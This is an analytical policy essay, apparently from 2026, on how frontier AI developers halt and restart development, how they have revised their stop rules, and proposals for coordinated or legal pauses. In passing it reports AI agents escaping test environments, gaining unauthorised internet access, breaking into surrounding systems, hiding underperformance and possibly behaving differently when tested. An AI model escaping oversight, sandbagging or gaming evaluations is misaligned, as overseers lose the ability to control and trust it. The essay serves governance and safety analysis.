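Alongside the pretraining delay, Anthropic announced a different kind of halt: for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't apply that model to research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. In a passage quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), Amodei says that even a limited delay prevents the tightest version of recursive self-improvement, where each new model immediately starts improving the next. The delay also gives researchers time to study the model first.

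The wait doesn't need a test result to trigger it, so measurement error can't cause a missed halt. Its weakness is that it ends on a set date, so a model that still worries researchers on day 14 may start work on day 15 unless another rule prevents it.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Global News presents the gap between that proposal and Anthropic's own practice as a sign that AI companies are under pressure to balance safety with investors' demands. Amodei says the company may lengthen its wait over time.

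The wait slows progress more if the new model is much better at research than the old one, which staff can keep using. The table shows the total number of days needed to build a successor with each waiting period, assuming it would take 60 days if the new model helped from the first day.

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
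| 1.2 times | 60 | 62 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 times | 60 | 67 | 90 | 105 |

If the new model speeds up research by a fifth, a 14-day wait delays its successor by only about two days. A 90-day wait would last longer than the project, so the new model would never contribute to that successor. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that Anthropic's rule mainly provides time for study and has little effect on the pace of development. Reece is more optimistic and thinks a 14-day wait would be effective at limiting the recursive part of self-improvement.

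It is still a short period for study. It is barely long enough for a METR time-horizon evaluation and is less than half of the 30 days that Anthropic allows itself to publish an analysis of a riskier internal model. Such a model could therefore be working on its successor before outsiders had read about the danger. A 60-day wait would leave time for both the tests and the publication if Anthropic identified the danger early.

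The wording leaves some gaps too. The 14 days begin "after training", so it's unclear whether staff may use a checkpoint for research while training continues. Anthropic would also have to decide which models advance the frontier and which work aims to improve capabilities. For example, an engineer might ask a new model to speed up software used for both safety experiments and the next training run. Without a rule for such mixed cases, the team doing the work would probably decide for itself.

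### What a checkable restart condition would say

When OpenAI stopped training in September, it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Los Angeles Times. Anthropic will extend its pretraining delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Both conditions depend on the company's own judgment. Outsiders can find out whether training has restarted, but not whether that judgment was well founded.

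A restart condition should require an explanation of what went wrong, checked by someone outside the project, because fixing only the visible problem may not prevent another incident. On 5 July, OpenAI's security team began investigating an outage that the company's agents had caused. Staff blocked a known weakness and rebuilt the affected service, and the security evaluations resumed. Agents had unintended internet access again by 8 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed within days. The repair had dealt with the outage, but the people in charge didn't yet understand the behaviour that caused it.

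The next table turns the sort of work OpenAI did before its October restart into conditions with a clear result. The numbers are illustrative.

| What the company must show | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|
| It understands the failure | The team can reproduce the failure in a safe copy of the environment, and an outside evaluator confirms that the fix prevents it |
| The shutdown works | 59 unannounced drills in a row succeed, each within five minutes |
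| Monitors notice the behaviour | They page staff within 15 minutes in 95 of 100 replayed incidents, including some that their developers haven't seen |
| The environment is secure | An outside team with a stated budget finds no way out that escapes the monitors in 14 days |
| The model behaves better | It makes no attempt to escape in 3,000 realistic trials |
| The restart can fail safely | A small run operates for two weeks without a severe alert before the large one begins |

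The number of drills is set at 59 because a shutdown that failed 5% of the time would have just under a 5% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of succeeding in all of them. A perfect record would therefore be good evidence that the failure rate was below 5%. One successful demonstration would be only weak evidence of reliability, because a shutdown that failed half the time would have an even chance of passing.

The number of trials also matters when measuring behaviour. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI didn't give the number of trials when it announced the result and explained its plans for Astra's release. No attempts in 30 trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, compared with about 0.1% for no attempts in 3,000. These figures don't account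 for the possibility that Astra recognised the test and behaved differently because of it.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a general criterion on 30 November. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the first criterion focuses on whether people can still monitor the models. This criterion could also serve as a restart condition if it had a pass mark. Judging by OpenAI's experiment with hidden underperformance, requiring monitors to catch 90% of cases would have allowed work on Sol and kept Astra on hold.

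A company can't write every condition for restarting before it knows what will fail, but it can publish the condition after a halt begins and before the tests that decide whether work resumes. Nobody can then adjust the pass mark to fit the results. If some details would help attackers, the company can give them to an evaluator and publish only the required result. The company also needs to state which work may resume first. In July, OpenAI said it had earlier halted internal use of one model, then restored limited use after new tests and monitoring. A staged return like this would give staff evidence from real work while the most dangerous uses remained on hold, and it would make a strict condition easier to accept.

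Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer pauses a good first step. But he told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He added that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed 18 days after Fortune published his remarks. The September pause had a clearer scope and restart condition than the summer one, but OpenAI again devised both after the event. Anthropic's 14-day wait comes closer to what Adler asked for because the company announced it before the models it will apply to. METR's staff inside Anthropic could also make the wait verifiable by checking what each new model works on during its first two weeks.

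## How companies have rewritten their stop rules

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a voluntary promise, and the company could shorten or drop it before its next model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their safety policies since 2023. Some of these changes were unavoidable, because the first versions predate reasoning models and most AI agents. But a company can also avoid a halt by changing the rule while the model and its test results stay the same. This is rule drift, a change over time in the limit, the trip level or the promised response.

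### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't comply with the safety procedures for their level. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, quotes this passage. Anthropic also promised to define the tests for each safety level before it developed models at the level below.

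Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but changed how Anthropic would decide whether a model needed them. Anthropic replaced preset tests with a reasoned case that the model was still far enough from the threshold. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. It dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of testing couldn't support a precise number. It also extended the time allowed between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had left staff too little time to improve their methods.

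These are respectable reasons, and an argued case puts the burden of proof on the company. But it removes the one thing staff couldn't reinterpret, a result on a test chosen before anyone knew the score. The longer interval also gave models more time to improve between assessments.

In the same version, reaching the threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own no longer triggered stricter safeguards, only more testing and faster preparation. In March 2025, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the next level's tests in advance, saying that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. In May 2025, it narrowed the security standard for its third safety level, ASL-3, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

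### The end of the unconditional pause

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the general duty to pause. Anthropic split its old commitments into plans it would carry out regardless of what others did, and recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not promise to follow alone. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, led the rewrite.

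Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons besides competition for rewriting its stop rules. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question either, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the highest security standards. Anthropic could have defined its later safety levels to make compliance easy, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

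GovAI also argues that if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold triggers a costly pause, the company has a reason not to declare it. This is a flaw in the old policy, but it is a stronger argument against letting the company make the declaration than against the pause itself, because an outside evaluator with that power would lose nothing by using it.

In April 2026, Anthropic added a note in version 3.1 of its policy that it might pause even in cases the policy didn't cover. The current wording is that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing". Nothing in version 3.0 had prevented a pause, so the note confirmed a freedom the company already had. The note doesn't specify any finding that would lead to a pause.

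### The dispute over version 3.0

GovAI's first reaction was negative, but it became more favourable after a closer reading. Its main worry was that the change removed a deterrent to carrying on. Under the old promise, Anthropic would have been in visible breach if it deployed a model without the promised safeguards, whereas now it can report that the risk is unacceptably high and deploy the model anyway. GovAI also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

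On balance, though, GovAI preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. It valued the new risk reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, and pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. GovAI had never thought a pause was likely, and every earlier version of the policy had contained an escape clause.

thezvi agrees that announcing the change early was better than breaking the promise later, but holds Anthropic responsible for having made it. People joined the company, defended it or left it alone partly because they believed the policy was binding. When a critic complained that the first version didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, reports that Anthropic employees told him on more than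 a dozen occasions that the policy tied their hands.

Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, concedes much of this. Thomas writes that the first version and many employees' remarks made the policy seem far more ironclad than was justified, and that this showed poor judgement. Thomas still considers version 3.0 an improvement, because nobody had managed to write sensible, precise thresholds years in advance. According to Thomas, staff could read early discussion of a policy similar to version 3.0 from January 2025, so Anthropic was already discussing a replacement when it published two further versions of the old policy.

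The two assessments differ most over which commitments remain. GovAI counts several that don't depend on what rivals do, including the existing safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. In a second post under the same title, thezvi calls the document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change the contents at any time. Anthropic does have that power, but it also had it under version 1.0.

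thezvi also promised to admit error if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. Whether Anthropic's two training delays in 2026 are long enough to meet that test is debatable, but they do show that dropping the duty didn't end the practice. The policy required neither pause, however, so they give little reason to expect one when stopping would cost more.

### Five definitions of automated research

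Anthropic has reworded its threshold for automated AI research more often than any other.

| Version | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Models that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: models that can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher, and models that dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute |
| 3.0, February 2026 | One level: two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace in a single year |
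| 3.1, April 2026 | A revised version of the same test, with what Anthropic called "some substantive changes" |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The current test, based mainly on a doubling of the pace |

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed the entry-level researcher threshold. Under the old policy, if a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Under version 3.0, the company makes no such promise at any capability level, though it recommends something similar for the industry.

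Anthropic's July revision excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown from the threshold. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI research tools restored it, AI would have doubled the pace without any observable acceleration. Anthropic doesn't count this case because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may simply continue. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

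Anthropic has also changed its Roadmap since July. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company removed one goal on 19 October, after completing it.

### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set four levels of risk and required OpenAI to score each model before and after safeguards. OpenAI could continue developing a model that scored High or below after safeguards, but had to stop if the model still scored Critical.

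OpenAI's 2023 halt depended on a measured reduction in risk. The April 2025 version replaced this with a promise to halt until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, so the halt can end once the company has written down a standard. A separate clause still requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. OpenAI had a fair reason to abandon the old scoring, which repeated the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place. A low score might show only that the model had learned to refuse, and the risk would remain if someone found a way around the refusals.

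OpenAI also rewrote the Critical level itself, with mixed effects.

| Area | Critical in December 2023 | Critical in April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, first route | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Does so in many hardened, critical systems | Easier to trigger |
| Biology and chemistry | Includes helping anyone at all to create a known threat | OpenAI removed this route | Harder to trigger |
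| AI research | Conducts research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a twofold gain in computing efficiency | Is a superhuman research scientist, or sustains five times the 2024 pace for several months | Harder to trigger |
| Replication and escape | Survives and copies itself in the wild, or steals its own weights despite existing security | OpenAI moved replication to a list for further study | No halt |
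| Persuasion | Can convince almost anyone to act against their own interests | OpenAI handles persuasion through other policies | No halt |

OpenAI explained that it now tracked only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It said that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that the scenarios for self-replication weren't yet developed enough. The decision on self-replication looks worse after the escapes of 2026. Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI would have had to examine whether its models could both escape a test environment and steal their own weights. The Hugging Face incident wouldn't necessarily have been Critical under that wording, because escaping a test environment is not the same as stealing weights.

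In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, 11 days after it had said it couldn't rule out that Astra was at that level. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in an announcement that still linked to the 2025 version. No new version appears to have come out by early December, three months after the designation.

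OpenAI has changed its practice without changing the framework. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes new safety cases, frontier training with no live internet access, and a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. If monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the system stops the work automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A central control system can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

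The automatic stop is closer to a development circuit breaker than anything in the framework, because a defined event triggers an immediate halt. But OpenAI announced it in a blog post, which has no change log, so the company could relax the rule without leaving the record that a new version of the framework would.

It is also less clear who maintains the framework. The 2023 version made OpenAI's Preparedness team responsible for maintaining it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

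### How the published frameworks scored

The policies were weak by the standards of other industries even before the 2026 changes. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the process. One criterion is whether the company commits to pausing development when it can't achieve the required safeguards.

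Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Nearly all the frameworks failed to specify capability thresholds for pausing development. This is compatible with METR's higher count of policies with conditions for halting development, because Stelling and colleagues also judged the quality of each condition.

A vague condition is easier to weaken unnoticed than a precise one. When OpenAI replaced "all software projects" with "many" hardened systems, readers could see which way the threshold had moved, but they would not be able to if a company changed "when necessary" to "where appropriate".

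### Corrections and loosenings

A company may correct a stop rule so that it tracks the hazard more accurately, or loosen it because a model is close to triggering it, which lets work continue that the company had previously thought too dangerous. The two changes can look alike, and a single edit can do both, so the company's stated reason isn't enough to tell them apart. It helps to compare what the old and new wording would each require for the same model.

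OpenAI's change to the first hacking route fixed a flaw in the 2023 wording, which required a model to be able to break into all software. No realistic model could do that, so the route would hardly ever have triggered a stop. OpenAI's published evidence on Astra, which concerned a browser and an operating system, would have fallen far short of that standard. Astra might still have been rated Critical under the 2023 rules through the second route, novel attacks on hardened targets, which OpenAI left almost unchanged.

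Anthropic's July 2026 revision seems to have been a genuine clarification, though its timing looks suspicious at first. It took effect on 8 July, one week before the date on which the company's August risk report assessed its models. METR later calculated from that report's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and it attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. On that estimate, progress without AI would have run at about 1.19 times the old pace, so AI had made it about 1.65 times as fast (1.97 ÷ 1.19). The reading that Anthropic ruled out gives this lower figure rather than the observed pace, so it would probably not have caught those models.

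The insider exclusion of May 2025 is harder to judge. Anthropic first put its ASL-3 safeguards into force that month. It argued that the biological weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of people tricking the model, and that the few employees able to steal it didn't change the risk much. That may be right, but Anthropic reached this conclusion just as it had to meet the standard, and an outsider can't tell whether it would have met the old standard.

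Removing the entry-level researcher threshold comes closest to loosening a rule as models neared it. The policy no longer requires Anthropic to determine whether Claude can replace an entry-level researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models had in some cases "clearly approached" the thresholds. Opus 4.6 had just saturated the tests that the company used to show that its models didn't need stricter safeguards. Anthropic could reasonably argue that replacing a junior researcher isn't dangerous in itself, but that is a better argument for moving the threshold than for dropping the affirmative case.

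### A review for rule changes

A company could settle most of these arguments by reviewing each change before it takes effect. The review proposed here has five steps.

1. Keep every version of the rule online, with its dates.
2. Apply the old and new versions to the same recent models, using the same test results.
3. Publish every verdict that differs, with the reason for the change.
4. Name the people who approved it.
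5. Bar any loosening close to a pending decision.

A company can immediately adopt a new rule that stops a model the old one let through. But if the new rule clears a model the old one would have stopped, the company needs evidence that the old threshold was wrong, and someone who wouldn't gain from continuing should have to approve the change.

The second step would miss a change that loosens the rule shortly before a model reaches the old trip level. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 70 hours and the company raises the trip level from 95 to 120. The verdicts on existing models stay the same, but if time horizons keep doubling at the latest rate, the halt would come about five weeks later. Reviewers therefore also need to apply both versions of the rule to a forecast of the next model. As with test results, they should compare the new rule with the oldest version as well as the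 previous one.

The fifth step needs care because a frontier company nearly always has a decision pending. Anthropic released four models between June and November 2026, so a complete ban on changes near a release would leave it no time to repair a bad rule. It would be more workable to let the change take effect but judge any model already in training under both the old and new rules, and apply the stricter result. The company could then fix its policy at any time, but rushing to loosen a rule would not help a model already in training.

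Rules written in words are harder to reapply than numerical thresholds. Two people who weren't involved in the revision could each apply both versions to the same evidence. If they can't agree on what the old version implied, their disagreement is also worth publishing, because it means the rule wasn't precise enough to stop anything reliably.

### What the companies' procedures cover

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
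|---|---|---|
| Keep every version | Promises to keep the current version online and log the changes | Included a change log in 2025; the 2023 version is still online |
| Apply old and new rules to the same models | No requirement | No requirement |
| Publish changed verdicts | No requirement | No requirement |
| Name the approver | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes; the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The Safety Advisory Group recommends changes; the chief executive or a designate decides |
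| Bar changes near a decision | No; Anthropic must publish a change by the day it takes effect | No |

Anthropic has a better approval process for rule changes than OpenAI, where the executive who decides whether to halt can also rewrite the rule for halting. OpenAI's board can reverse the decision, but changes to the rule don't need its approval. OpenAI commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year, which helps keep the rules current but doesn't prevent a badly timed revision.

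Anthropic's change log is also unusually informative. It gives reasons for many of the changes, including some that weakened the policy, and most of the history here relies on it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report, which would be a natural place to publish the verdicts under both versions.

Anthropic already applies a similar idea to its Roadmap. It has committed to avoid weakening a goal simply because it missed it, and it archives each old goal with the original wording, target date and outcome. Extending both practices to the thresholds would take little extra work. Anthropic also commissions an outside review, about once a year, of whether it has followed its own procedures. If reviewing rule changes became one of those procedures, the outside reviewers could check that too.

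OpenAI could go first, since it is still rewriting its Preparedness Framework. It could publish the verdicts on Astra and on the model behind the Hugging Face incident under the 2023, 2025 and new versions together. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union, repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold for hacking almost word for word as its highest tier. If the new Preparedness Framework changes that threshold and the Frontier Governance Framework doesn't, readers will be able to see the difference.

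## Halts that bind more than one company

A company's stop rule stops only that company, even if it stays unchanged for years. Competitors could go on training, a worry that comes up whenever a company considers a halt. Proposed remedies range from agreements between companies to laws that would let a government stop any of them.

### The argument from competition

Anthropic argues against stopping alone because a careful company's halt may leave the least careful companies in the lead. The company that halts may also lose customers and staff. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to.

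The argument's strength depends partly on the size of the lead. A company three months ahead can halt for six weeks and still be in front when it restarts, even if its rivals don't slow down. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. But it estimates that Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up if American ones halted, because much of their progress comes from copying American models and algorithms. These are rough estimates, and an American rival with its own research would depend less on the company that stopped. Still, a leader's halt can slow its followers, contrary to the simple version of the argument.

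The argument also assumes that rivals would carry on. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused or postponed some training without announcing an agreement. According to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*, Sam Altman wrote in September that competitive pressure must not push AI capabilities ahead of the industry's ability to understand and monitor them. None of these halts has yet lasted long enough to show whether a rival would take advantage of it.

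The danger from the company's own model is easy to overlook. Suppose three companies each have a 1% chance per month of causing an irreversible disaster, a figure the AI Futures Project uses to illustrate what a regulator might tolerate. If one company halts, the total risk falls from about 3% a month to about 2%. The halt would increase the total risk only if it made the other two more than 50% more dangerous. That could happen if they cut corners to take the lead, but they might also feel less need to hurry. If the halted company's monthly risk had been 2% and the others' half a percent each, the others' risk would have to more than triple.

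The value of halting alone depends on the kind of danger that triggered the halt. If attackers can already get the same help from a rival's model, withholding another one achieves little. But if a model is trying to escape from its developer's computers, a rival's recklessness doesn't make it safer to keep that model running. The argument that rivals will continue anyway is therefore a better reason against leaving the industry for good than against halting for a few weeks when a model reaches a trip level.

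### Competitor clauses in company policies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both built the argument into their policies. In Appendix A of version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay its own development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A model might therefore have to wait in March but not in June because a rival had caught up, even though the model was no safer. Outsiders would find it hard to check who was leading, since the strongest models are often unreleased.

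OpenAI's clause lets the company lower the safeguards it requires in a capability area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make the clause harder to abuse than a general appeal to competition, but the last one is a low standard when the other developer is careless. If that developer's safeguards blocked 60% of attacks, OpenAI's could drop from blocking 99% to 70% and still meet it. Most of the protection therefore comes from the judgement about overall risk.

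Clauses that take competitors into account are easier to defend for release than for development. A rival's product can change how much harm another release would add, but it doesn't affect whether a company can control a model during training. A circuit breaker could therefore allow for competitors only when deciding whether to halt a release.

### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett proposed a five-step scheme in 2023 in which a dangerous result at one company would stop work at the others too.

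1. Developers, or an outside auditor, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, including fine-tuning, and pauses related work.
3. The developer, an auditor or a regulator notifies other developers, who pause work on similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
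5. Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

A stricter threshold for restarting keeps a borderline model from being halted and restarted with every noisy test result. The third step is the most ambitious, because a company would have to stop on account of a model it had never seen. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise this.

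| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides on a restart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pauses | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer | Developers can ignore the pressure |
| A contract between developers | The developers | The developers together | A developer can pay the penalty and carry on |
| One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | Developers may not trust one body with so much power |
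| A legal duty | A regulator | The regulator | Laws take time, and companies may lobby to weaken them |

They considered the shared auditor especially promising, but thought the law should eventually require pauses. METR is the closest thing to a shared auditor today, but it can't make Anthropic or its competitors pause.

A halt that binds more than one company needs a way to verify that each company has stopped. An auditor has to know that the model it tested is the one the company is using. The version of GPT-4 that outsiders examined before its release was not the one released. Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing the two models' outputs on a secret set of questions, or comparing hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one weight changes. Matching hashes are strong evidence that two models have identical weights, but companies update their models so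 often that the auditor would have to repeat the check constantly.

Research that continues during a pause is harder to detect. A company might stop its large runs but keep improving its algorithms on small ones, then make a sudden leap when the pause ends. Safety work can have the same effect, because some techniques for making a model better behaved also make it more capable. Alaga and Schuett would limit the data and computing power available for such work and set a maximum acceptable gain in capability.

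Companies could also misuse the scheme. The leading company might declare a false alarm to hold the others back, and a company that had fallen behind might welcome a pause to catch up. Publishing test results and protecting whistleblowers would make both kinds of misuse riskier.

### Competition law

Competition law may forbid companies from signing a contract to halt development together. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans unreasonable restraints of trade. An agreement not to build a better product could fall under either, even if everyone who signed it was worried about safety. Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts may not accept the public benefit as a defence.

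They suggest that each company make its own promise without discussing it with the others, or deal only with an auditor who passes on the warnings. The companies could also consult the authorities first or ask for an exemption, as other industries have done on matters of public importance. A shared perplexity limit would raise the same problem if the companies negotiated it among themselves, but the legal risk would probably be smaller if each company adopted a limit that an outside body had published.

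Inc. Russia reports that Altman wanted a slowdown mechanism that neither let the largest developers use regulation to shut out competitors nor looked like collusion between them. According to ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*, he nevertheless argued in September that companies shouldn't wait for an antitrust exemption before acting, although they would need Washington's help to coordinate internationally. Not waiting is sensible for measures a company can take alone, such as admitting outside evaluators, but it doesn't solve the problem of a joint halt.

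### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement and the White House Accord

Anthropic called in June 2026 for a globally coordinated way to pause, the first frontier company to do so explicitly, according to Axios. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development if that becomes necessary, but it doesn't ask for a pause. Its stated reason is that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone.

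The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta. The statement is good evidence that people in the industry take the problem seriously, but not that they agree on a solution. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design them voluntarily before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

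The main agreement since then is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which is probably what Altman means by the "White House Accords". President Donald Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes a two-page document with four layers of control:

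- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. None of the four layers sets a trip level or requires a halt, and the accord doesn't oblige a company to stop when a competitor's model fails a test. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that companies were already taking or had already promised some of these steps.

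CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that under the accord, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor for model safety by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and its board committee is to aim to meet and review compliance. These arrangements could provide some of the people and information that a joint halt would need. The regular meetings would be a natural place to agree on what the other companies should do when a test fails at one of them, if competition law allows it.

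Amodei no longer thinks voluntary measures are sufficient. He wrote in his November essay that "the only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law" (quoted in UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). He wants companies to assess risks before each new training run and before internal use, and he wants a regulator that can ban the release of a model that is too dangerous. The law he wants would also impose the waiting period before a new model helps build its successor.

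### Four bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways for the government to order a halt, none of which is law. The table compares four. The details for the FRONTIER Act come from the text that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July.

| Bill | Trigger | Who decides | What can be stopped | How long | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | "Imminent catastrophic risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Secretary of Commerce | Training, internal use and deployment | Up to 45 days for a provisional order; up to 90 for a final one, which the secretary can renew | Hearing before an officer the secretary appoints; no court can block a provisional order before a final one exists |
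| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident outside testing, such as loss of control, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Secretary of Homeland Security | Deployed systems and possibly some internal use, but not training | No time limit | Within 48 hours; the secretary decides within five days, and the order stays in force meanwhile |
| MONITOR Act | The model has no approval | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Release | Until the model gets approval | Not reported |
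| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The model seems unacceptably dangerous, or poses a "serious and immediate danger" | Secretary of Commerce | Release; emergency orders can halt dangerous models | Not reported | The sponsors promise due process |

Of the first two bills, only the FRONTIER Act could stop a training run. It also has the better rule for ending a halt, since each order must describe how the developer can remove the risk and what would justify lifting the order. An order automatically covers modified versions of the model and any models trained on it, which makes it harder to continue the same work under another name. The Kill Switch Act has no procedure for ending a shutdown, but it requires companies to maintain the technical means to shut down their systems, and the government to check that they have obeyed an order. That requirement looks well chosen after OpenAI's automatic shutdown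 failed in September.

Defying an order could cost $10 million a day per violation under the FRONTIER Act and $20 million a day under the Kill Switch Act. At the FRONTIER Act rate, a single violation of a 90-day order would cost $900 million if it lasted the full 90 days. That would be painful but affordable for a company like Anthropic, whose stock market listing in November raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. The FRONTIER Act's criminal penalties, which include up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations, would be a stronger deterrent.

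Neither bill would clearly have stopped the work behind the Hugging Face incident, although the Kill Switch Act's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during structured testing and covers systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have had to find that a disaster with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage was imminent, and a break-in at one company falls well short of that.

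Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, whereas the revision would let them keep stronger laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with the two newest proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before each release of an advanced model, so a missing or inconclusive test would leave the model on hold.

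Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and public use. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources used for a model. This power comes closest to a legally binding circuit breaker for development. A limit on the pace of progress would apply even if no single test had found a dangerous ability, though CAISI would first have to solve the problems of measuring that pace.

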